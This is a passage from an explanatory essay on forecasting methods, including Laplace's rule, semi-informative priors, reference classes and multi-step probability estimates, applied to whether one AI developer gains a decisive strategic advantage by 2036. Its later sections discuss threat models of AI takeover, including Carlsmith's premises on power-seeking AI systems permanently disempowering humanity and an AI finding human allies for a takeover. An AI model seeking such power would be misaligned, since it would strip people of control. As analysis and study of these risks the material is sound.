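For the running question, the result depends on how the forecaster lists the outcomes, even though the facts are the same. The list "one dominant developer, or not" has two items, so dominance gets 50%. "One developer on top, two, or several" has three, so dominance gets 33%. "A dominant American developer, a dominant Chinese one, a dominant one from elsewhere, or none" has four, and three of them involve dominance, so it gets 75%.

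People tend towards equal probabilities even when they have evidence. In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's judged probabilities were biased towards an equal split across whichever events were listed, an effect called *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it.

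Wording alone can have this effect. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked one group how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two outcomes. They asked another group how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. On questions of this kind, 49% of people given the second wording answered with an equal share for each outcome on the longer list, such as one in seven for Sunday, compared with 19% of people given the first. In another study, they had people read part of a recommendation letter and judge the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median answer was 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with the other.

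Those groups were small, with 32 to 53 people in each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated the two experiments and two others with 603 Americans and found partition dependence in most of the scenarios. But seven of the eleven effect sizes were smaller than the originals and two were indistinguishable from zero, according to Espinosa (2025) in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*.

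Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a weighted average of what the person's evidence supports and an equal share for each outcome listed. Suppose a forecaster's evidence alone supports 4% for a dominant developer, and the equal share has a weight of 30% (both figures are invented). If dominance is one of two outcomes listed, the forecaster will answer 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%. If it is one of nine, the answer will be about 6%. Forecasters can therefore ask themselves the question in two or three forms, each with a different list of outcomes. A large gap between the answers is a sign that the choice of list is strongly affecting the estimate. Giving a range doesn't solve the problem, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same bias in people's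 lower and upper bounds.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Everyone agrees that the event has not happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to use such a fact by imagining someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* gives the probability that it will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The second assumption applies the principle of indifference to the unknown chance instead of the outcomes.

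In the running question, each year is one *trial*, with an unknown chance p that some developer gains a decisive strategic advantage. The formula follows from a simple game:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and let it be p.
2. Draw another such number for each year. The event happens in that year if the number is below p, which has a probability of p, as it should.
3. After n years, the event has not happened only if p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers drawn so far. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of this is 1/(n + 1).
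4. By the same reasoning, the probability that the event does not happen in n + m years is 1/(n + m + 1).
5. Dividing the result of step 4 by that of step 3 gives the probability of m more years without the event, once n have passed: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance that the event happens at least once in the next m years is the remainder:

P = m/(n + m + 1).

The running question has ten years left, 2027 to 2036, so m is 10. One natural place to start counting is 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of AI. Then n is 14, and the chance is 10/25, or **40%**. Another is 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a research field. Then n is 70, and the chance is 10/81, or **12%**.

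The start date matters this much because the rule compares the length of the future period with the length of the past one, and ten years is a much larger fraction of 14 years than of 70. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the count should begin when the event becomes much more likely than before. For nuclear war, that is when a second country has nuclear weapons. A decisive advantage through AI has no such obvious date. Someone could argue that no system built before 2027 could have provided that advantage, which would make n zero and the probability 10/11, or 91%. The post recommends averaging over several plausible start dates, and averaging the results for 2012 and 1956 gives 26%. That is a reasonable compromise between the two dates, but it does not correct any fault in the rule itself.

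The length of a trial makes far less difference. Counting from 2012 in months instead of years makes n 168 and m 120, which raises the answer only from 40% to 41.5%, because n and m grow in the same proportion. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After T years without the event, the chance of t more years without it is 1/(1 + t/T). With T = 14 and t = 10, that is 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of a dominant developer.

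Trial length matters when the record contains very few trials. In one example, a region has had no earthquake for a decade. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet, while one who treats each year as a trial gets 52%.

### The first year gives the rule away

With n at zero and m at one, Laplace's rule gives 50%. Applied at the end of 2012, it would have given a 50% chance that some developer would overpower every government on Earth during 2013, and a 91% chance that one would do so by the end of 2022. Anyone with any knowledge of the world would have rejected those figures.

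The excess makes the later estimates too high as well. By the end of 2026, the rule's estimate for the following year has fallen to 1/16, but only because 14 years have passed without a dominant developer. The rule ignores what people knew in advance, such as that armies are hard to defeat and that ambitious technologies usually take decades. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* traces the fault to the assumption that all values of p are equally likely. That assumption makes a value between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed.

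### Semi-informative priors

A *prior* is a probability held before taking some body of evidence into account. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster put some common sense into it. The method has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
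- The number of *virtual successes* controls how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The name comes from reading Laplace's rule as if someone had already seen one success and one failure before the count began.
- The *start date* determines how many failures there have been.
- The *trial definition* is what the forecaster counts, which can be years, research effort or computing power.

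If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

P = m/(N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For the running question, a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a start in 2012 give a probability of 10/(100 + 14 + 10 − 1) = 10/123, or about **8%**.

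| First-trial probability | Counting from 2012 | Counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 40% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 14% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 8% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1% |

The start date makes almost no difference in the lower rows, although it mattered a lot under Laplace's rule. A first-trial probability of 1/100 with one virtual success amounts to expecting an even chance of the event within the first 99 years, so 14 years without it are unsurprising and lower the chance for the next year only from 1/100 to 1/114. The fact that no developer has come to dominate so far is therefore weak evidence that none will.

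The number of virtual successes also has little effect on the estimate. Using half a virtual success lowers it from 8% to 7%, and using ten raises it to 9%. Davidson prefers a value between a half and one, because higher values make the estimate change too little after failures and much lower ones make it drop sharply after only a few.

The answer therefore depends on the first-trial probability. The 1/100 used here is an illustration, taken from the top of the range Davidson favoured for AGI, which runs from 1/1000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300. Davidson based that range partly on comparisons with other ambitious technologies and called all of the arguments fairly weak. A decisive strategic advantage requires both very capable AI and rivals who fail to keep up, so there is a good case for a lower value. At 1/300 the answer is 3%.

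A forecaster may also doubt that such an advantage can exist at all, as Patell and Guest do. Davidson's method gives "impossible" a share of the starting probability and updates it with each failure. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the share was 30% in 2012. Fourteen years without a dominant developer raise it to 33%, and allowing for impossibility lowers the estimate for the running question from 8% to 5%. Under Laplace's rule, the same years raise the share from 30% to 87%, and the estimate drops from 40% to 5%. It makes little sense to become nearly sure that something is impossible because it didn't happen in 14 years. Davidson regards such jumps as a strong reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities.

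The choice of what to count as a trial can affect the estimate, although the length of a trial hardly matters. When Davidson counted years, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%. It was 8% when each trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% when each was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system. These estimates were higher because research effort and computing power were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years ahead. Calendar years are the safer unit for the running question, because more chips and researchers can help a leader's rivals as much as the leader.

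### The 2021 figures for AGI

Davidson defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's central estimate for the same date was 8%, which he reached by combining the three ways of counting trials and assuming an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Other plausible inputs gave between 1% and 18%. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%.

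Readers can easily confuse the first-trial probability with the forecast it produces. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise clear explanation of the method, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His best guess is actually 1/300, which leads to a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make that chance about 15%.

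These figures, from 2021, are out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%, because this method lowers the probability with each year that passes without AGI. Experts surveyed by 2021 already gave higher probabilities than Davidson did, and rapid progress since then has led most forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Davidson also listed conducting scientific research among the tasks on which AI was not close to human performance, which is no longer true.

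### Objections to the method

A year of AI development is not much like a coin toss. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected on the forum LessWrong that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that giving one a probability makes no sense. The objection is stronger for the running question than for AGI, because many researchers are trying to build AGI but few developers would describe world domination as their aim.

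Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a curve showing how likely the event is to come early or late, and that a forecaster can judge the curve directly. The forecaster can ask whether an even chance of a dominant developer within a century of 2012 sounds right, instead of asking about a first trial. Davidson expects that other reasonable curves, based on the same judgements about difficulty, would change the AGI estimate by less than a factor of two. This answers the objection to the word "trial", but the forecaster still needs a basis for the judgement about the century.

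The assumption of a constant chance is harder to defend. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that technology improves, so AGI presumably becomes more likely over time. The same should be true of a decisive advantage, at least until something such as a halt intervenes. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, so the yearly chance starts very low, rises and later declines. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because Davidson made no assumption about how many steps remained.

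Fourteen years is less than a few decades, so this reply is only limited reassurance for someone counting from 2012. An example shows how large the error could be. If the annual chance that a dominant developer emerges is 1% in 2027 and stays there, the chance over ten years is about 10%. If it starts at 1% and grows by a fifth each year, the ten-year chance is 23%. Both patterns are invented, but the second is hardly extreme for a technology changing this quickly.

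The method's most serious limitation is that it ignores visible progress. It would give the same 8% if AI had not advanced since 2012. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately, and describes the result as what would be reasonable for a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. Other evidence is supposed to be added afterwards, and this is a fair defence as long as people use the figure that way. The method is also pointless where direct evidence is very good, and Davidson gives the example of predicting the next iPhone's release date once Apple has announced it.

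Leaving evidence out is also difficult in practice. A forecaster who picks 1/50 over 1/100 because recent AI systems are impressive has already used the evidence of progress, and will count it twice if they update on it later. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing a first-trial probability that a well-informed person could have chosen at the start date, and writing down their reasons.

### Using the starting figure

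The lower the starting probability, the stronger the later evidence must be to reach a given estimate. A starting probability of 8% means odds of 2 to 23, so reaching an even chance takes a combined likelihood ratio of 11.5 from the evidence about computing power, secrecy, the speed of AI research and everything else. Starting from Laplace's 40% takes a ratio of only 1.5, which a single piece of news could supply.

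The calculation also makes disagreements easier to locate. If one forecaster starts at 1% and another at 14%, the table shows that the difference comes from their first-trial probabilities, 1/1000 and 1/50. They can then argue about whether a dominant developer initially seemed likely to take a thousand years to emerge or fifty, and look for past cases that might settle it.

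## Look for precedents and decide how far they apply

To choose between a first-trial probability of 1/50 and one of 1/1000, a forecaster needs some idea of how often anyone has gained this kind of power before. Nobody has gained it through AI, but governments have raced each other to build weapons and companies have taken over markets, and the forecaster can count how those cases turned out. The counts lead to very different probabilities, so the main task is to decide which of them apply.

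### The outside view

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described a team Kahneman had worked on that was writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

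The members had based their guesses on their own plans and progress, which is the *inside view*. The expert's answer used the *outside view*, which sets aside the details of the case and looks at what happened in similar ones. *Reference-class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed it for transport planning:

1. Choose a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one.
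2. Find out how those cases turned out.
3. Start from the typical result, and move away from it only for stated reasons.

In a sample of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that railways cost 45% more than planned on average, and roads 20% more. A planner with a $1 billion estimate for a railway should therefore start from about $1.45 billion. For a yes-or-no question, past cases give a *base rate*, the share in which the event happened.

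This works for railways because people have built many of them, for similar purposes, and recorded what they cost. Forecasters have no such set of similar cases for a decisive strategic advantage.

### One case, many classes

A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. Each class has a different death rate, and she is the only member of the class of people who share everything about her. This is the *reference-class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it troubles every theory of probability that offers real guidance, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Hájek partly solves it by treating every probability as relative to some condition. Her chance of dying given that she smokes and her chance given that she runs can then both be correct,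 but Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one she should act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

Research on markets shows how much the classes can differ. Early studies found that almost half of *market pioneers*, the first firms to sell a new kind of product, had the largest market share. But those studies covered only surviving firms and let each firm classify itself, and 52% of the firms in the main database said they were pioneers. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used articles and books, many of them written while each market was forming, to identify the firms that had sold first. In the 36 product categories with good enough records, 47% of the pioneers had failed and only 11% were market leaders.

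Golder and Tellis also looked at *early leaders*, the firms with the largest share while a market was first growing quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and 53% of them still led. A 1983 article in *Advertising Age* listed 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923. Of these, 19 (76%) still led in 1983, though the list covered only markets with unusually stable shares.

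The chance that a leading AI company will keep its lead is 11%, 53% or 76%, depending on whether it resembles the first seller, the early leader or Coca-Cola. Today's AI companies most resemble the early leader, because they grew large by investing huge sums in a technology that others had helped to start. But 53% is probably too high, since the figure falls to 44% for markets that began after the Second World War. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* also finds that pioneers have lower market shares and fail more often where later entrants benefit most from newer technology, as they do in AI.

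Leading a market is also much easier than reaching the economic gap defined earlier, in which one developer earns more than all its rivals combined for five years. The early leaders had an average share of 28%, though some technology companies do far better. Google had about 89% of American web searches in 2020, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. These examples show that a near-monopoly can last for years, but they can't be used as a base rate, because people think of them only because they lasted. A fair count would start with a list of technology markets from, say, 2000 and follow all of them.

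Neither Google nor ASML can overrule a government. An American court found in 2024 that Google had broken the law to protect its search monopoly, and the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. So the answer to the running question can be no even for a company that controls almost all of a vital market.

### Races between governments

The Cold War provides closer precedents because the United States and the Soviet Union both treated certain technologies as vital to their security or prestige.

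| Technology | First country | Approximate months until the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States | 4 |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

The second country took a median of 20 months to catch up in the six races. A capability lead has to stay above 12 months for a full year, so the second country must take at least 24 months to catch up. Three of the six races meet that test.

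The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the American project. Shulman (2011) points out that Britain, the third nuclear power, had formally taken part in that project, so both followers had help that an AI developer's rivals might lack. But the Soviet Union began its all-out effort only in August 1945, after the Americans had used the bomb, whereas the leading AI developers are already spending as heavily as they can. That is a reason to expect shorter gaps in AI. Shulman adds that gaps as long as those between the early nuclear powers could be decisive if AI progress became very fast, because the leader could then secure a monopoly far more easily than the United States could have.

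People disagree about whether the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was a decisive strategic advantage. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

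The second reader has the better case, at least for the first years, when the American stockpile was tiny. American persuasion also failed when Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. But the United States never threatened a first strike, so nobody knows what that would have achieved.

The same readers argued about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Sceptics pointed to disease, hostage-taking and the many local people who joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that an AI trying to take over the world would find human allies too. That is a fair reply, but Spain had no such advantage over its European rivals, who had similar weapons. The conquests are evidence that a very large gap in technology can be decisive, but they provide little evidence about whether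 such a gap could open between AI developers who are now only months apart.

Being first with a more ordinary technology has brought a much smaller advantage. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power between countries.

None of the six Cold War races clearly gave anyone power over all governments. But even if each race had a 39% chance of producing a world-dominating power, all six would fail to produce one about 5% of the time. A broader class of precedents adds a little evidence. In the 267 years from 1760, roughly the start of the Industrial Revolution, to 2026, no state or company could overrule all the others, unless the nuclear monopoly counts.

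### Sudden jumps

A developer might also get far ahead through one abrupt advance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures how often technologies have jumped like this. It expresses each jump as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that it skipped. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If an invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

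AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 12 (32%) had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. It had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the 32% as a loose upper bound. That figure also covers each trend's whole history, which in some cases spans many centuries. The average rate was 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about 1% over ten years. A forecaster who used 32% for the period up to 2036 would therefore overestimate the probability by a factor of about 30. Neither of the two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition up to AlexNet, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

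A sudden jump in technology gives its maker power only if the new ability matters and rivals are slow to copy it. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, but the American monopoly lasted only four years. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years of progress in the height of structures, but height gave its builders little power.

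| Class | Cases | Base rate | Meaning of "dominant" | Main disanalogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market pioneers | 36 | 11% lead the market | A weak form of the economic gap | Today's AI companies were not the first to sell AI |
| Early market leaders | 36 | 53% still lead | A weak form of the economic gap | Mostly household goods, whose technology changes more slowly |
| Google and ASML | 2 | None, since both come to mind because they lasted | Economic gap | Each sells one kind of product, while AI could affect every industry |
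| Cold War races, by length of lead | 6 | 50% | Capability lead | Each race was for a single device |
| Cold War races, by power gained | 6 | 0%, or 17% if 1945–49 counts | Decisive strategic advantage | No device helped to design its successor |
| Years since 1760 | 267 | No cases, or one | Decisive strategic advantage | Almost all of them came before AI |
| Technology trends | 38 | About 1% per decade for a large jump | None directly, though a jump could cause a capability lead | The measures say nothing about who benefits |

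Long leads and lasting market leadership are fairly common, while power over all governments has no clear precedent. Someone who gives the running question 50% because early leaders usually keep their position has changed the meaning of "dominant" partway through the argument.

### The dispute over precedents

The economist Robin Hanson relies heavily on precedents. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he compared advanced AI with the transitions to farming and industry. Both made the world economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory took over, because useful knowledge leaked and others copied it. Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread in a similar way.

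Yudkowsky objected that the old cases lack the feature that matters most. An AI system that can do AI research could help build its successor, and each successor would be better at the job, whereas a steam engine can't invent a better one. If that feature is what would let one developer get far ahead of the others, technologies without it provide very little evidence about whether this will happen, even if there are many of them.

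Farming and industry are also only two cases, which is too few for a proper reference class. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, credits Yudkowsky with the point that people often call a mere analogy reference-class forecasting. A proper reference class has more members, and they resemble the new case more closely.

A weakness of Yudkowsky's objection is that almost every case has some unique feature. Kahneman's curriculum team could surely have explained why it was unlike the teams that took seven years. Anyone who sets precedents aside should therefore name the unique feature, explain how it changes the outcome, and give a probability that it will do so in time.

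The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested where the line might fall in a comment on the reading-group post. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but wrote that without them "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional." This allows a forecaster to give each side some weight:

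P(dominance) = q × P(dominance if progress is explosive) + (1 − q) × P(dominance judged from precedents),

where q is the probability of explosive progress before the deadline. Suppose the two chances of dominance are 25% and 5% (invented figures). Someone who thinks like Hanson and sets q at 10% gets 7%. Someone closer to Yudkowsky who sets it at 90% gets 23%. They agree about history and disagree about q, and evidence about AI research can change q.

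Kokotajlo objects that people use "outside view" not only for reference classes but also for extending a trend, trusting experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and thinks the shared name makes the other methods seem more accurate than they have been shown to be. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead. One critic replied that the distinction is still useful and that people should ask one another what they mean. Either way, anyone who says that dominance is unlikely "on the outside view" should be able to name the reference class and give the count behind the claim.

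Precedents can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage. Gaps of that length are common, so Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

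Kokotajlo concedes that no country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs carried the designs abroad. The argument therefore holds only if leaks and copying stay about as slow as they are now while invention speeds up. If invention and copying both become ten times faster, a three-year lead shrinks to about four months, which equals only three years of progress at the old rate. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the post's key arguments was "importantly flawed". Hanson and Kokotajlo both start from the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson assumes that its leaks will recur, while Kokotajlo assumes that its gaps in military strength will.

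### Choosing classes before seeing the answer

With this many classes available, a forecaster can find one to support almost any opinion. The best protection is to make the choices before working out the rates:

1. Write down which meaning of "dominant" the question uses, and leave out every class that measures something else.
2. Define each class by a rule that someone else could apply, such as "technologies that both superpowers raced to build", and count every case that fits, including the failures.
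3. Decide how to classify doubtful cases, or plan to do the calculation both ways.
4. Score each class from 1 to 3 on how well the outcome matches, how similar the causes are and how complete the count is. Multiply the three scores to get its weight.
5. Name any feature that sets AI apart, and give the probability that it will matter.
6. Only then work out the rates and combine them.

For the running question, the first step leaves two classes. The years since 1760 might score 3 for outcome, 1 for causes and 3 for completeness, giving a weight of 9. The Cold War races might score 3, 2 and 1, giving a weight of 6. These scores are illustrative.

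Setting the base rates to zero would be overconfident, but Laplace's rule can be used instead. With 267 years and no cases, it gives a 3.6% chance over the next ten years. With six races and no cases, it gives a 12.5% chance for the next race. Those races were all over technologies that somebody built, so the 12.5% has to be multiplied by the chance that transformative AI arrives in time. Using the invented 60% from earlier, the result is 7.5%. The weighted average of 3.6% and 7.5% is about **5%**.

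If the American nuclear monopoly counts as a decisive strategic advantage, the two rates rise to 7% and 15%, and the average to about **10%**. Giving the classes equal weight would raise the average by less than one percentage point in either case. The judgement about 1945 to 1949 matters far more than the weights, so extra research time is better spent on those four years.

Neither figure yet accounts for explosive progress, which enters the estimate through q. Like the 8% from Davidson's method, both rest largely on the fact that nobody has achieved this kind of dominance so far. They are therefore alternatives to the 8% as a starting figure, and a forecaster who used them to update it would count the same fact twice.

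## Break the outcome into steps and routes

The starting figures treat dominance as a single event, but most evidence about AI bears on only part of it. For example, a measurement of how much AI speeds up research helps show whether AI will automate research, but not whether the leader could keep its secrets. Such evidence is easier to use if the forecaster splits the outcome into smaller events and gives each a probability. Some are *steps*, which must all happen, and others are *routes*, any one of which is enough.

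For steps, the *chain rule* gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. If the forecaster estimates them that way, the rule is exact, even when the steps affect one another.

For routes, the easiest method is to work out the chance that they all fail and subtract it from 1. If the routes are independent,

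P(A or B or C) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)).

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model made of steps *conjunctive* and one made of routes *disjunctive*. Adding a step can only lower an estimate, and adding a route can only raise it. Real outcomes usually involve both steps and routes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the chain rule to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. That outcome would count as a no on the running question, but the same method applies. The report covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.

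| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
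| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise, such as someone building these systems out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He acknowledged that low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

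A breakdown also helps people see where they disagree. One reviewer of the report kept Carlsmith's first and last probabilities, raised the middle four to between 75% and 90%, and got 30% overall. The two agreed about when such systems would be possible. They differed most over how hard the systems are to make safe and whether people could contain the damage.

### The running question in steps

Suppose a forecaster expects a decisive strategic advantage to come about in four steps, with these invented probabilities:

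1. AI systems take over most AI research well before the end of 2036: 0.7.
2. The leader's advantage then grows until no rival can catch up: 0.3.
3. The leader keeps it, despite spies, sabotage and attack, until it could overrule everyone else: 0.5.
4. No government takes over the project: 0.5.

The product is 0.0525, or about **5%**. Out of 2,000 possible futures, AI takes over AI research in 1,400. The lead becomes too large to close in 420 of those, the leader keeps it in 210 of the 420, and the project stays out of government hands in 105 of the 210.

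The fourth step should be dropped, because a state-run project also counts as a yes. Dropping it doubles the estimate to **10.5%**. A forecaster who pictures a company ruling the world could easily include this step, because it is part of that story. The 10.5% is slightly too high, since a government might break up the project instead of running it.

These steps also describe only one route to a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a newcomer finds a method that rivals can't copy in time, and a 5% chance that a government merges its country's developers into a project with so many chips that nobody else can compete. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.895 × 0.97 × 0.95, or **17.5%**.

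The independence assumption makes little difference here. If no two routes could happen together, the total would be their sum, 18.5%. If the two smaller routes could succeed only if the main one did, the total would be 10.5%. The true total must lie between these figures. The estimate has more than tripled, from 5% to 17.5%, although the forecaster hasn't changed any of the first three probabilities.

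### The multiple-stage fallacy

Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of steps often come out too low. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

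One of the three mistakes Yudkowsky blames is treating optional steps as required, as with the government takeover above. This mistake doesn't seem to have mattered much in Silver's forecast.

Another mistake is failing to take the earlier steps into account. Someone who imagines Trump winning the early contests should also imagine having underestimated his popularity, and raise the later probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely raise them enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's low initial figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely error was giving a candidate who had already passed four stages only an even chance at each of the last two.

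The third mistake is avoiding extreme probabilities. Suppose an outcome has a 90% chance, and someone splits it into 20 equally likely steps. Each step then needs a probability of about 99.5%, which sounds overconfident. A person who cautiously gives each step 95% ends up with 36% for the whole outcome.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects how Carlsmith divided up the argument. Soares's own quick estimates were 69% with six steps and 77% with three, and he took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided this error either.

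### Steps that share a cause

Failing to take earlier steps into account does the most damage when several steps depend on the same thing. Suppose developers' secrets either leak easily or hardly at all, and the two are equally likely. Three steps towards dominance each have a 0.9 chance if secrets are safe and a 0.1 chance if they leak. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 0.5 chance, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5^3, or **12.5%**. The correct answer is

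0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 = 0.365, or **36.5%**.

The chain rule gives the same answer with the right inputs. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, secrets are probably safe, so the probability of the second step rises to 0.82. If both happen, the probability of the third is 0.89. Their product is 36.5%.

In a reply to Soares, Carlsmith answers this problem by making the shared cause a separate premise. The forecaster first asks whether secrets are safe, then works through the steps separately for each case. Carlsmith suggested very fast AI progress and general incompetence in society's response as possible shared causes for his own argument.

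A forecaster's estimates for two steps can also be linked even if neither step affects the other. Carlsmith doubts that the difficulty of making AI safe has much to do with how soon it arrives. But someone who learns that a pessimist was right about one has some reason to trust the pessimist about the other.

In 13 of the 15 pairs formed by Carlsmith's six premises, his reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one. This suggests that many of their separate judgements came from a general optimism or pessimism about AI. The evidence is weak, because there were only about a dozen reviewers and the 15 correlations overlap. The correlations also describe differences between people, while the chain rule depends on how a single forecaster thinks the events are linked.

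In the running question, the probability that the leader keeps its advantage is conditional on the advantage having already grown beyond reach. That growth would suggest that the leader's secrets had been fairly safe. A forecaster who forgot this might give the step a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, which would lower the probability of the main route from 10.5% to 6.3%.

### Defences of the method, and the opposite error

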